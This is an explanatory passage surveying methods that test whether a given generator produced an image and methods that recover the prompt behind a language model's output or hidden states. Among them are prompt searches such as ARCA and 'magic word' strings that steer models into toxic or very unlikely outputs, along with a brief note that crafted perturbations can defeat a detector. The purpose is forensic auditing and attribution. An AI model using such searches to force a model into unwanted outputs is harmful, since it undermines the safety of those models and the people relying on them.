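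Wang and colleagues accept that the assumption about the search is false in practice, as the stuck ProGAN searches showed. They meet the first assumption by counting all the random noise the generator draws as part of its input. This is mathematically sound, but it gives the search more numbers to adjust, which is what weakened the test for StyleGAN.

The proof also requires the disputed image to be the generator's exact output, which image files rarely are. Albright and McCloskey point out that even a lossless format rounds the colour values to whole numbers, which moves the image slightly outside the set the generator can produce. A genuine output then has an error above zero, and an image from elsewhere could have a smaller one.

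Even a perfect search on an exact image would show only whether the model could have produced it, because the theorem counts any image in the model's output space as "belonging" to the model. If a model could produce every image, there would be no non-belonging images for the theorem to apply to.

### LatentTracer: starting from the encoder

RONAN's random starts work badly on Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues retested RONAN in the 2024 paper on latent generators that introduced searching for the decoder's input alone. When they used it to detect pictures from version 1.4, RONAN correctly flagged 477 of 500, but it also flagged 485 of 500 pictures from version 2, which gave it an accuracy of 49%.

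They traced the failure to the starting point. When they began searches at various distances from the latent that had produced a picture, the nearer starts led to lower errors in fewer steps. A random start is far from that latent, but the encoder can supply a much closer one, because Stable Diffusion's training makes its encoder and decoder nearly undo each other. If the decoder turned a latent *a* into the image *x*, the encoder's output for *x* should be close to *a*. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance to the true latent was 1.93 from a random start and 0.019 from the encoder's latent.

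Their method, LatentTracer, therefore starts with the encoder's latent and improves it by gradient search, changing only the input of the decoder:

$$a_0 = E(x), \qquad a_{k+1} = a_k - \eta\, \frac{\partial L(D(a_k), x)}{\partial a_k},$$

where *E* is the encoder, *D* the decoder and *η* the size of each step. The search needs about 100 steps instead of 400, and about 22 seconds per image instead of 88. The encoder's latent alone isn't enough. When Wang and colleagues skipped the search and decoded it directly, the errors of pictures from versions 1.5 and 2 overlapped, because the encoder only approximates the latent. With the search, those errors separated almost completely, and LatentTracer averaged 93% accuracy against other generators.

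The threshold again comes from Grubbs' test on 100 of the model's own images, so, like RONAN's, it does not control the false positive rate. The recovered latent also gives no information about the prompt or the starting noise. It is an input to the decoder, and someone can give the decoder a latent that no prompt produced, for instance by encoding a photograph.

### FLIPAD: undoing only the last layer

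Laszkiewicz, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion*, went one step further towards the output and inverted only the generator's last layer. They begin with a tiny example in which this can prove that a picture did not come from the model. The "generator" takes four numbers and produces a picture of nine pixels. It multiplies a small pattern by each input number in turn, places each copy one pixel further along or down, and adds up the overlaps. For the pattern with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3) and the inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the picture is

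$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & a & b \\ 2a & 3a+2b+c & 3b+d \\ 2c & 3c+2d & 3d \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the picture

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 & 6 \\ 4 & 12 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now change the centre pixel from 4 to 4.001 and leave the rest alone. The top row still requires *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and the bottom left corner still requires *c* = 2, so the centre must be 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. No input gives 4.001. The altered picture can be as close to a real output as one likes and still be impossible for this generator. (Rounding to whole numbers would erase the difference, so the proof would not survive saving the picture as an ordinary file.)

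Real generators usually lose this property at the last layer. In one GAN in their experiments, 262,144 numbers go into that layer and only 12,288 colour values come out. Every picture then has infinitely many exact solutions, so its error is zero, as the nesting of layers would suggest. A test at this layer therefore has to look at which solution a picture needs. A second small example shows why that can work. Two generators can both output the point (1, 1), but one stretches its random input in one direction and squeezes it in the other. That generator lands within 0.1 of the point about once in 1,290 draws, compared with about once in 430 for the plain generator.

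Their method, FLIPAD, picks the solution closest to what the last layer normally receives. It first undoes the final fixed function of the network to get an array *o* from the picture, and then solves

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \lVert G_L(z) - o \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z - \bar z \rVert_1,$$

where *G*ₗ is the last layer, *z̄* is the average of the values that reach it when the model generates pictures, and *λ* sets how strongly the solution is pulled towards that average. This is a form of a well-known statistical problem called the lasso. It has no false valleys for the search to get stuck in, and under mild conditions it has only one solution, so the tester needs no repeated random starts. FLIPAD then trains an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal cases look like, on the solutions for the model's own pictures and for pictures from one other source.

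FLIPAD's accuracy was above 97.5% on each of eight small GANs trained on faces or bedrooms. Laszkiewicz and colleagues also adapted the older full search to the same task. Its accuracy was between 63% and almost 100% on faces, and between 50% and 65% on bedrooms, where chance is 50%. The full search's results were much worse than those reported in the GAN-era studies, partly because the test no longer had a fixed list of candidate models to choose from.

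FLIPAD distinguished images made by Stable Diffusion 2.1 from those made by four other versions with 91% to 93% accuracy. The same detector without inversion reached 89% to 93%, and a comparison of the faint noise patterns in the images reached almost 94%. So the recovered values added little on the one widely used generator in the study.

### Recovering the noise behind a diffusion image

To get back to the start of a diffusion model's run, the tester has to undo the denoising steps as well as the decoder. With *z*ₜ for the array of numbers at step *t*, a common form of the step is

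$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\, \varepsilon(z_t, t, p) + \sigma_t n_t,$$

where *ε* is the network's estimate of the noise in the array, given the prompt *p*. The numbers *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ and *σ*ₜ come from the sampler, the rule for taking steps, and *n*ₜ is freshly drawn noise. Some samplers, such as the usual form of DDIM, set *σ*ₜ to zero, so that the starting noise and the prompt fix the whole run.

In that case the tester can encode the image to get the final latent and then work backwards. Each backward step needs *ε* at *z*ₜ, which is the array the tester is trying to find. Testers usually compute *ε* at *z*ₜ₋₁ instead, since neighbouring arrays differ little. This adds a small error at every step, and the errors build up. The tester also needs the prompt, sampler and number of steps that the user chose.

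Rebuilding an image by running the model backwards to noise and then forwards again is weak evidence that the model produced the image. Image editors use the same procedure on real photographs, because it gives them noise from which the model can approximately rebuild the photograph. A gradient search through the full model is also slow. Laszkiewicz and colleagues spent about ten hours fully inverting 12 Stable Diffusion images.

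If *σ*ₜ is above zero, the starting noise can't be recovered exactly, even with perfect arithmetic. For example, ignoring the network, suppose a step adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a single number. A result of 1 could have come from 1 with no noise or from 0.7 with noise of 0.3, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which. A run of 50 such steps on an early Stable Diffusion model draws more than 800,000 random numbers, but the final latent has only 16,384 numbers.

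Counting all this noise as input, as RONAN's theorem does, makes the model deterministic again. But the search would then have more numbers to adjust than the picture has colour values, and noise at a single step can move the array anywhere, so the tester would have to check how probable the required noise is. For 16,384 independent draws from the standard bell curve, the length of the array (the square root of the sum of squares) is almost always within 2 or 3 of 128, so noise with a length of 200 would suggest that the model did not make the picture in the supposed way. A length near 128 is much weaker evidence that it did, since a photograph run backwards can also give noise of about that length.

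Another method is to search for the seed, which determines the noise at every step, including the steps that add fresh noise. A tester who knows everything except the seed could in principle try every possible one. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, so at one second per picture the search would take one graphics card about 136 years, or 1,000 cards about seven weeks.

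## Testing an image against a model's autoencoder

LatentTracer starts with the latent that a model's encoder gives for an image and then searches for a better one. A cheaper test leaves out the search. The tester encodes the image, decodes the result and measures how much the image changed on this round trip:

$$R(x) = D(E(x)), \qquad L_1 = L(R(x), x),$$

where *L* is the average squared difference between the colour values. If the decoder produced the image, the encoder's latent should be close to the original one, so the image changes little. Most photographs and most pictures from other generators change more, because the round trip pulls them towards something the decoder can produce.

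A single round trip is a poor test, because simple pictures leave small errors whatever their source.

### Two round trips instead of one

RONAN handled this problem by dividing the error by a second model's error on the same image. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, who are a different team from the one behind RONAN and LatentTracer, get a similar correction from a single autoencoder. They send the image through twice and divide the first error by the second:

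$$t = \frac{L_1}{L_2}, \qquad L_2 = L(R(R(x)), R(x)).$$

The first pass through the autoencoder produces a picture that has nearly the same content as the original and certainly came from the decoder. The second error therefore measures how much this autoencoder changes its own pictures of this scene. If the original image also came from this decoder, both passes should cause about the same amount of change, and the ratio of the first error to the second is close to 1. Otherwise, the first pass causes extra change and the ratio is clearly above 1.

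Suppose a photograph of a clear sky has errors of 0.0004 and 0.0001, and a generated picture of gravel has errors of 0.0030 and 0.0028. Judged by the first error alone, the photograph looks more like the model's work than the gravel does. Dividing the first error by the second gives 4 for the photograph and 1.07 for the gravel, which correctly ranks the gravel as more likely to be the model's.

Fine texture still makes the ratio fluctuate, so AEDR multiplies it by a homogeneity score that compares the grey levels of neighbouring pixels. The score is 1 if all neighbours have the same grey level and falls as the differences between them grow. If every neighbouring pair differs by one level on a 32-level scale, the score is 0.5. AEDR sets its threshold using 500 of the model's own images, so, like RONAN's and LatentTracer's thresholds, it does not control the false positive rate.

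AEDR needs only the ability to run the encoder and decoder. It takes about 1% of LatentTracer's time and is much more accurate on some newer generators, such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1. LatentTracer's search can rebuild almost any picture with FLUX.1's autoencoder, and it wrongly attributed 476 of 500 SDXL pictures to FLUX.1. AEDR wrongly attributed about 117 of the same 500. In distinguishing Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures from those of each of six other generators, AEDR was at least 99% accurate.

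### Comparing the errors frequency by frequency

By the time anyone disputes a picture, it has often been through a messaging app or an editor. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, a paper from the AEDR team, argue that such processing can distort AEDR's ratio even when the evidence of the source survives. Their method, SpCon, takes the two difference images *r*₁ and *r*₂, which show what each round trip changed. It splits each into 16 frequency bands, from broad patches of colour to the finest detail, and does this separately for red, green and blue. For each colour *k* and band *b* it computes

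$$z_{k,b} = \log B_b(r_{1,k}) - \log B_b(r_{2,k}),$$

where *B* is the energy (the sum of squares) in that band. The result is 48 numbers per image. With a single band and the three colours added together, it would be the logarithm of AEDR's ratio before the homogeneity correction.

Comparing the errors within each band helps because an edit can change the overall ratio while leaving the ratio in each band the same. For example, a belonging image might have a first error with energy 90 in coarse patterns and 10 in fine ones, and a second error with 90 and 5. The overall ratio is 100/95, or 1.05. If an edit multiplies the fine-pattern energy of both errors by ten, the overall ratio rises to 190/140, or 1.36, and the image looks foreign. The ratio within each band is still 1 for the coarse patterns and 2 for the fine ones. Real edits rarely affect both errors by exactly the same factor, so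 some distortion remains.

SpCon therefore also learns what the 48 numbers usually look like after editing. It fits a probability distribution to 100 images from the model under test, both unedited and after each of six common edits, and scores a disputed image by how well it fits. The three settings differ in the other images available:

- Target-Only uses no images from anywhere else.
- External-Reference adds images from outside sources that are not among the suspects. In the experiments these were ImageNet photographs and pictures from a generator called Kandinsky 3.
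- Known-Reference adds images from the actual alternatives, meaning the other sources that the disputed image might have come from.

In the last two settings, the score is the difference between how well the image fits the model and how well it fits the other sources.

### Reliability on edited images

The SpCon benchmark covers seven generators, including three versions of Stable Diffusion, SDXL and two versions of FLUX. For each generator, the test had to separate 500 of its images from 3,500 others, which were ordinary photographs and images from the other six generators. The generators all used the same prompts, so an image's subject did not reveal its source. Wang and colleagues ran the test under 35 conditions, one without editing and 34 with a single edit each. They also sent images through Telegram, WeChat and Facebook.

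Even on unedited images, LatentTracer's AUROC fell from 0.998 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.544 on the generator PixArt, a score barely better than guessing. AEDR's AUROC stayed above 0.99 on all seven generators. The table gives the average AUROCs over the seven.

| Condition | AEDR | SpCon, Target-Only | SpCon, External-Reference | SpCon, Known-Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
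| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.917 | 0.958 |
| Each side shrunk to 7/8 | 0.602 | 0.858 | 0.941 | 0.989 |
| Mirrored or turned upside down | 0.603 | 0.879 | 0.897 | 0.948 |
| Cropped to 5/8 of each side, then enlarged | 0.509 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.754 |
| Three social platforms | 0.903 | 0.858 | 0.937 | 0.973 |

Brightening a picture by 20% hardly affected AEDR, but mirroring it did, even though mirroring is much less visible and only moves the pixels. The decoder presumably leaves fine patterns with a particular orientation, so it would not produce a mirrored version of its own output.

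SpCon's advantage comes from more than its extra reference images. When Wang and colleagues gave AEDR's single number the same references and statistical treatment, its AUROC on edited images in the External-Reference setting was 0.744, against 0.939 for SpCon's 48 numbers. The choice of edits SpCon learns from matters more. With seven other sets of six edits, Known-Reference scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on edits it had not learned from.

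In a separate test of several edits in a row, Known-Reference's average score fell from 0.984 after one edit to 0.863 after two and 0.643 after three. It scored below 0.77 on every sequence that included resizing, and 0.537 when images were rotated, resized and then compressed. The platforms may well apply more than one edit too, but their default processing in this test was evidently milder.

The appendix reports detection rates at low false positive rates. For each generator, Wang and colleagues set one threshold that accepted at most 1% of other images in a calibration set, and used it for every condition. On unedited images, AEDR caught only 75% of a generator's own pictures, despite its AUROC of 0.997, while Known-Reference caught 99.8%. On edited images, AEDR caught 22% and Known-Reference 69%, with actual false positive rates of about 1%. On the platforms, AEDR caught 16% and Known-Reference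 66%.

Known-Reference requires pictures from the plausible alternatives, which a tester with an image of unknown origin may not have. For that tester, External-Reference is the fairer guide. It caught 40% on the platforms. With only the model's own images, SpCon caught 9%, fewer than AEDR.

So if the picture has circulated online, a failure to match is only weak evidence that the model didn't produce it. The strength of a match as evidence depends on the base rate. Suppose one in 100 pictures a tester checks came from the model. Known-Reference's actual false positive rate on the platforms was 0.7%. Among 10,000 pictures, it would correctly flag about 66 and wrongly flag about 68.

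### Image models that generate tokens

Autoregressive image models choose tokens one after another, as language models do, but each token stands for an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of short vectors. The program looks up the vectors and arranges them in a grid, and a decoder turns the grid into pixels. A generated picture therefore starts from exact codebook entries, while encoding a photograph generally produces vectors that don't exactly match any entry.

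Zhao, Kerner and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation*, turned this into a test. They first need an inverse decoder *D*⁻¹, which takes a picture and returns the vectors it came from. The model's own encoder does this badly for most of the models, which they attribute to its having trained on real images. So they train it further on 10,000 to 50,000 pictures from the model under test, for which the right vectors are known. This took between 5 and 42 hours on one graphics card. The test then measures how far the recovered vectors *f* are from their nearest codebook entries:

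$$\mathrm{QuantLoss}(x) = \lVert f - Q(f) \rVert, \qquad f = D^{-1}(x),$$

where *Q* replaces each vector with the nearest entry. If the codebook held only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, a recovered value of 1.02 would look generated and one of 1.4 would not.

Some models, such as VAR, add up codebook entries from several resolutions, so the nearest entry at any one resolution may not be the one the model used. For these models, Zhao and colleagues search over all resolutions together. At a 1% false positive rate against ImageNet photographs, this raised the share of VAR's pictures that QuantLoss detected from 0.4% to 95%, but it also raised the time per picture from about a hundredth of a second to about eight seconds. They also compute AEDR's ratio with the inverse decoder as a second signal, and multiply the two signals where that helps.

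The evaluation covered five autoregressive models and one diffusion model that also uses a codebook. It compared each model's pictures with three sets of photographs and with the pictures of the other five models. At a 1% false positive rate, the test identified at least 99% of the model's own pictures in 47 of the 48 comparisons. The exception was Infinity against photographs from LAION, a large collection of web images, where it identified 86%. Infinity's recovered vectors were hardly closer to the codebook than those of photographs (average distances of 0.0109 and 0.0116), which leaves little margin for telling them apart.

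These figures are somewhat inflated, because Zhao and colleagues report whichever signal did best for each model. For example, QuantLoss alone caught 99% of Infinity's images when tested against ImageNet photographs, while the product of the two signals caught none.

QuantLoss works better than AEDR on edited pictures, at least for the model RAR. With an inverse decoder also trained on edited pictures, it caught 96% of RAR's pictures after strong JPEG compression and 98% after a resize to half size, again at a 1% false positive rate against ImageNet photographs. AEDR caught 9% and 0.2%. QuantLoss caught only 64% after heavy blurring, with pictures from Taming, an older autoregressive model, as the comparison.

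Changes made to avoid a match can weaken the test more than ordinary editing does. Nearly invisible changes designed to defeat QuantLoss cut its success on RAR's pictures to 49%, even with the more robust inverse decoder.

### Which model a match identifies

All of these tests examine the decoder, which produces the final pixels, and different models often have the same decoder. The Medium, Large and Large Turbo versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, have autoencoders that are identical byte for byte. When Wang and colleagues used SpCon to tell Medium from Large on unedited images, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.55, depending on the setting. Large and Large Turbo were somewhat easier to separate, at 0.71 to 0.77, probably because their pictures look a little different. A match with the Stable Diffusion 3.5 autoencoder is therefore evidence that an image came from that family, but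 very little evidence that it came from a particular version.

The problem is common because people who adapt an existing generator usually retrain the part that produces the latent and keep the autoencoder. A popular model's autoencoder is therefore likely to match pictures from many models that other people have adapted from it. Separate autoencoders can also be similar enough to cause confusion. When SpCon had to choose among the seven generators for pictures from the social platforms, it attributed 18% of those from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to version 1.5.

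A match is good evidence that the decoder produced an image's pixels, but weaker evidence that the model invented the picture. Zhao and colleagues took pictures that RAR had generated and ran them through the Taming autoencoder. The test then attributed them to Taming, because the second decoder had overwritten the traces of the first. Many image editors built on latent generators encode the user's photograph, alter the latent and decode the whole image, so a photograph with one retouched corner may match the editor's model everywhere. Someone could also produce such a match deliberately, to make a real photograph look generated or to blame a particular model.

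For autoregressive models, it seems possible to tell apart models that share an autoencoder. Zhao and colleagues tested two pairs of LlamaGen models, each pair with a shared autoencoder. After training the inverse decoder on one model's pictures, they could identify all of that model's pictures at a 1% false positive rate on its partner's. To check whether the inverse decoder had simply learned the subjects of its training pictures, they trained it on 500 categories of object and tested it on 500 others, and got the same result. Apparently the two models favour different combinations of tokens, and the inverse decoder works better on the combinations it has trained on. This is promising, but the evidence comes from a single family of models, whose members may differ more than a model and a lightly adapted copy would.

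### A classifier that needs only the image

Instead of using the autoencoder, a tester can also train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to identify which generator made a picture. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) does this with Raw-Patch Attribution, a method that uses a small network of about six million weights. It cuts a picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, scores each square for every candidate generator, and averages the scores. The small squares make the network rely more on low-level traces and less on the subject of the picture.

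With 750 training images per generator, the method identified the correct generator out of 25 for 98.9% of test images. About ten of the 25 share SDXL's autoencoder, so the part of a generator that produces the latent must also leave traces in the pixels. On a less tidy collection of images from 27 generators, including commercial ones with private weights, accuracy was 95.0%, and most errors were between closely related generators.

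Livne and colleagues also ran the classifier on the eight generators from the AEDR paper, choosing between two candidates at a time. It was right 99.5% of the time, against 95.1% for AEDR and 70.3% for LatentTracer. But the classifier was trained on hundreds of labelled pictures from both candidates, whereas AEDR needs pictures from only one. A version trained on edited pictures stayed accurate after compression, blurring, resizing or cropping, but they tested these edits only one at a time, and SpCon broke down on sequences of edits.

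A classifier is weak on generators it has never seen. Livne and colleagues trained theirs on 17 generators and then tested it with pictures from ten others as well. Its confidence score helped reject pictures from the new generators, but it worked worst on adapted versions of known models, which the classifier confidently mistook for a related model. If the tester can get labelled pictures from the new generators, retraining only the last layer takes about two minutes. The retrained classifier was right on 85% of the new generators' pictures, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 96% to 93%.

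| Method | Access to the model | Images needed in advance | What a match points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEDR | Running the autoencoder | 500 from the model | Any model with that autoencoder |
| SpCon | Running the autoencoder | 100 from the model, and preferably 100 from each of several other sources | Any model with that autoencoder |
| QuantLoss | Autoencoder weights and codebook | 10,000 to 50,000 from the model | Any model with that autoencoder, and possibly the individual model |
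| Raw-Patch Attribution | None | Several hundred from every candidate | The most similar candidate |

If a commercial generator's weights are private, usually only the company can run the autoencoder tests. An outsider can instead train a classifier on a few hundred pictures made with the service, as long as the company still offers the version that was available when the disputed picture appeared.

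## Recovering the prompt behind a text

The prompt is usually the missing evidence in a dispute over a chatbot's answer. Skapars and colleagues illustrate this with TriviaLLM, an imaginary quiz chatbot. A customer, User 58, publicly complains that it told their family "Your face is ugly", but doesn't reveal the prompt. The developer can't reproduce the insult, and to answer the complaint they must find the input that produced it or prove that no such input exists.

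Exact inversion means recovering the very prompt *x* that the user typed, given only the model and the output *y*. Weak inversion means finding any prompt *x′* that makes the output at least as probable as the real prompt did:

$$P(y \mid x') \ge P(y \mid x).$$

Researchers can check this inequality if they know *x*. User 58 has kept *x* secret, so the developer of TriviaLLM can only look for prompts that make the insult reasonably likely.

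Skapars and colleagues show how much the two goals differ by computing how probable GPT-2 makes "Your face is ugly" after three different inputs. After a direct request for an insult, the probability was 0.000 to three decimal places. After the compliment "Your face is pretty." it was about 0.000006. After a nonsense string that their search algorithm produced, which begins "degener Represent beautiful", it was 0.391. Nobody would type that string, yet it makes the insult about 69,000 times as probable as the compliment does.

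### Searching for any prompt that works

Many prompt searches change one token at a time. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called ARCA. For one position in the prompt, ARCA uses gradients to estimate how much each vocabulary token would raise the probability of the target output. It then computes the exact probability for the most promising tokens, keeps the best one and moves to the next position.

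Jones and colleagues ran ARCA and two older algorithms on toxic phrases of one to three tokens, taken from online comments. To rule out prompts that copy the phrase, they banned any prompt that shared a token with it. All the algorithms failed more often than they succeeded on three-token phrases. Some of those failures may be inevitable, because there may be no prompt that makes the model produce the phrase under greedy decoding. So Jones and colleagues also measured success on only the phrases known to have such a prompt, meaning that at least one run of one of the algorithms had found one. On GPT-2, ARCA did best by this measure, with a success rate of 58% for three-token phrases.

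A successful search is also weak evidence, because short prompts can steer a model to very unlikely outputs. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, searched for up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's top choice for the next one. They succeeded at least 85% of the time when the chosen token was already among the model's top 75. With four tokens or fewer, they could even move some of the lowest-ranked tokens to the top. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed and McCabe, 2023) reports unintelligible strings that produce much the same behaviour as ordinary prompts and often work on other models too. A prompt that closely reproduces the user's answer may therefore look nothing like what the user typed.

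Skapars and colleagues tested both kinds of inversion on 30 short prompts and answers from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their best search method, a genetic algorithm, keeps a population of candidate prompts, randomly replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps tokens, and favours candidates that make the answer more probable. After 200 minutes, it had achieved weak inversion for 99% of the answers and exact inversion for none.

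The 99% came from searches that started with a copy of the answer as the prompt. The copy alone achieved weak inversion for 86% of the answers before any search, and the final prompts still contained most of the answer's text. Searches that started from random tokens reached 31%. No search achieved exact inversion from any starting point, even in a longer experiment that ran for 40 hours on GPT-2 and on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. When the search started from the guesses of a model trained to predict prompts, it moved them further from the real prompts.

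If the developer of TriviaLLM finds a prompt that yields the insult, this does not confirm the complaint, because a prompt that tells the model to copy a sentence would presumably work about as well for one that User 58 had made up. A failed search does not refute the complaint either. Suppose half of all such complaints are honest, and a search finds a prompt for 31% of the honest ones and none of the forged ones. After a failed search, the complaint still has a 41% chance of being honest. The assumption about forged complaints is generous, since a search that starts from random tokens will sometimes find a prompt for a forged answer too. Jones and colleagues list certifying that a model lacks a certain failure among the problems their work leaves open.

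### Why the model's internal state identifies the prompt

A language model's hidden states contain much more information about the prompt than its output text does. A hidden state is a vector that the model computes at each position in a text and uses to score possible next tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last token. "Injective" in the title means that no two inputs share an output.

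1. Take two different prompts and measure the squared distance between their last hidden states. This distance is a function of the model's weights. The usual components of a transformer are smooth enough to make it real-analytic, meaning that near every point a power series gives its exact value.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.
3. The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that separate the two prompts. For example, if the prompts differ in an early token, one can set the attention so that the last position picks up that token.
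4. So the weights that make these two prompts collide have measure zero. There are only finitely many prompts up to the model's maximum length, so the weights that make any pair collide also have measure zero. Random starting weights avoid them with probability one.
5. A step of gradient descent with a step size between 0 and 1 can stretch and bend regions of possible weights, but it cannot squash a region that has volume into one that has none. The weights therefore still avoid collisions after any finite number of training steps.

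The theorem allows for deliberately constructed exceptions. For instance, if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other does not change the model's output.

It also assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, which computers don't have. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 32 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total. A token from this model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Prompts of more than about 7,700 tokens therefore outnumber the possible last states, so some must share one. Such collisions seem to be very rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no collision. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and again found none among more than 343 billion pairs per model.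 *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) also found none at full precision or with the models' intermediate results rounded to 8 bits, but a few with rounding to 4 bits.

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the hidden states. This works because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, and the prompt is *ab*. SIPIT runs the model on *a*, *b* and *c* in turn and compares each result with the recorded state at position one. Only *a* matches. It then compares *aa*, *ab* and *ac* with the recorded state at position two, and only *ab* matches. For a prompt of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of size *V*, this takes at most *T* × *V* trials, instead of the *V*ᵀ needed to test every prompt. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first,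 so it usually needs far fewer.

SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from each of two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered between 67% and 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2 with a slower method of their own, depending on how many candidate tokens they checked. Running the recovered tokens through the model made errors easy to spot. Correct prompts reproduced the recorded states almost perfectly, while the mismatch for wrong ones was about ten billion times as large by the end of the prompt.

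SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position, which a published answer doesn't contain. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from the last state alone to future work. (They also argue that a company that stores hidden states in effect stores its users' prompts, and should protect them accordingly.)

Different prompts can produce the same text even when they lead to different hidden states. For example, the model may give "Bogotá" a probability of 0.97 after "What is the capital of Colombia?" and 0.96 after "Which city is Colombia's capital?" Greedy decoding outputs "Bogotá" in both cases, so the answer doesn't show which question was asked. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 127 trillion three-token prompts but only 50,257 one-token answers, or about 2.5 billion prompts per answer on average.

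The full list of next-token probabilities contains information about the prompt that the chosen word alone does not. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can compute the last hidden state from this list, up to a fixed linear transformation. So two prompts that give the same word will almost always give different probabilities. In practice, how useful this is depends on how much of the list a tester has.

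### SODA: searching with and without logits

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, returned to the problem with a white-box search called SODA. It minimises one of two objective functions, depending on the available evidence. If the tester has only a text *y* of *m* tokens, the objective is

$$\Phi_{\text{txt}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big[ \max_a\, p(a \mid x', y_{<i}) - p(y_i \mid x', y_{<i}) \Big],$$

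where *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the output tokens before position *i*. Each term is the gap between the model's favourite token and the token in the text. If a candidate prompt gives "pretty" a probability of 0.5 and "ugly" 0.3, the gap is 0.2. The sum is zero exactly when greedy decoding reproduces the whole text. Many prompts can reach zero, because it makes no difference whether "ugly" wins with a probability of 0.4 or 0.9.

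If the tester also has the logits recorded when the real prompt *x* ran, the objective is

$$\Phi_{\text{logit}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big( p(\cdot \mid x', y_{<i}),\; p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \big),$$

where *d* measures the distance between two lists of probabilities. The injectivity theorem suggests that only the real prompt brings this sum to zero.

SODA avoids the jumps between words by blending tokens. A model normally reads each prompt token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. SODA lets the entries be any positive numbers that add up to 1, so a position can hold, say, 60% "dog" and 40% "cat".

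1. Start every position with an equal blend of the whole vocabulary.
2. Run the blend through the model and compute the gradient of the objective.
3. Adjust the blend to lower the objective, then pull it slightly back towards an equal mixture.
4. Take the token with the largest share at each position and run this real prompt through the model. Stop if the objective is zero, up to rounding error.
5. Otherwise repeat from step 2, clearing the optimiser's memory of past gradients every 50 to 75 steps and starting again from random values every 1,500.

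The pull towards an equal mixture matters most. On TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, SODA used the full logits of a single output token to recover 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens. Without the pull it recovered 20%, about the same as the best earlier method. ARCA recovered 10%.

The share of random prompts that SODA recovered exactly, token for token, falls sharply with length:

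| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100% | 98.5% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 Small (85M parameters) | 50,257 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 29.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 151,936 | 93.2% | 67.4% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0% |

Larger models are not necessarily harder to invert. Given the same number of search steps, GPT-2 XL is about as easy to invert as GPT-2 Small and easier than a Qwen model a third of its size, which Skapars and colleagues attribute to Qwen's larger vocabulary. However, each step takes longer on a larger model. Natural prompts are easier to recover than random ones. On TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 96% of snippets from children's stories and 88% of snippets from Reddit. With 100 different starts, it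 recovered a few natural prompts of up to 17 tokens. It did not fully recover any of 5,000 longer prompts, each 15 to 24 tokens long and containing invented personal data.

Skapars and colleagues also varied how much of the output SODA was given. They again used TinyStories-33M, with random prompts of at most three tokens and 1,000 search steps. The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly.

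| Known for each output token | 1 output token | 5 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | 0.7% | 5.7% | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Top logit | 1.6% | 11.6% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| Top 5 logits | 19.5% | 47.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Top 100 logits | 91.8% | 98.3% | 94.9% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 99.1% | 96.2% | 94.1% |

The top 100 logits, 0.2% of the total, are almost as useful as the full set for recovering the prompt. Text alone is much less useful, even though the prompts tested were no more than three tokens long.

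### SODA as a test for forged answers

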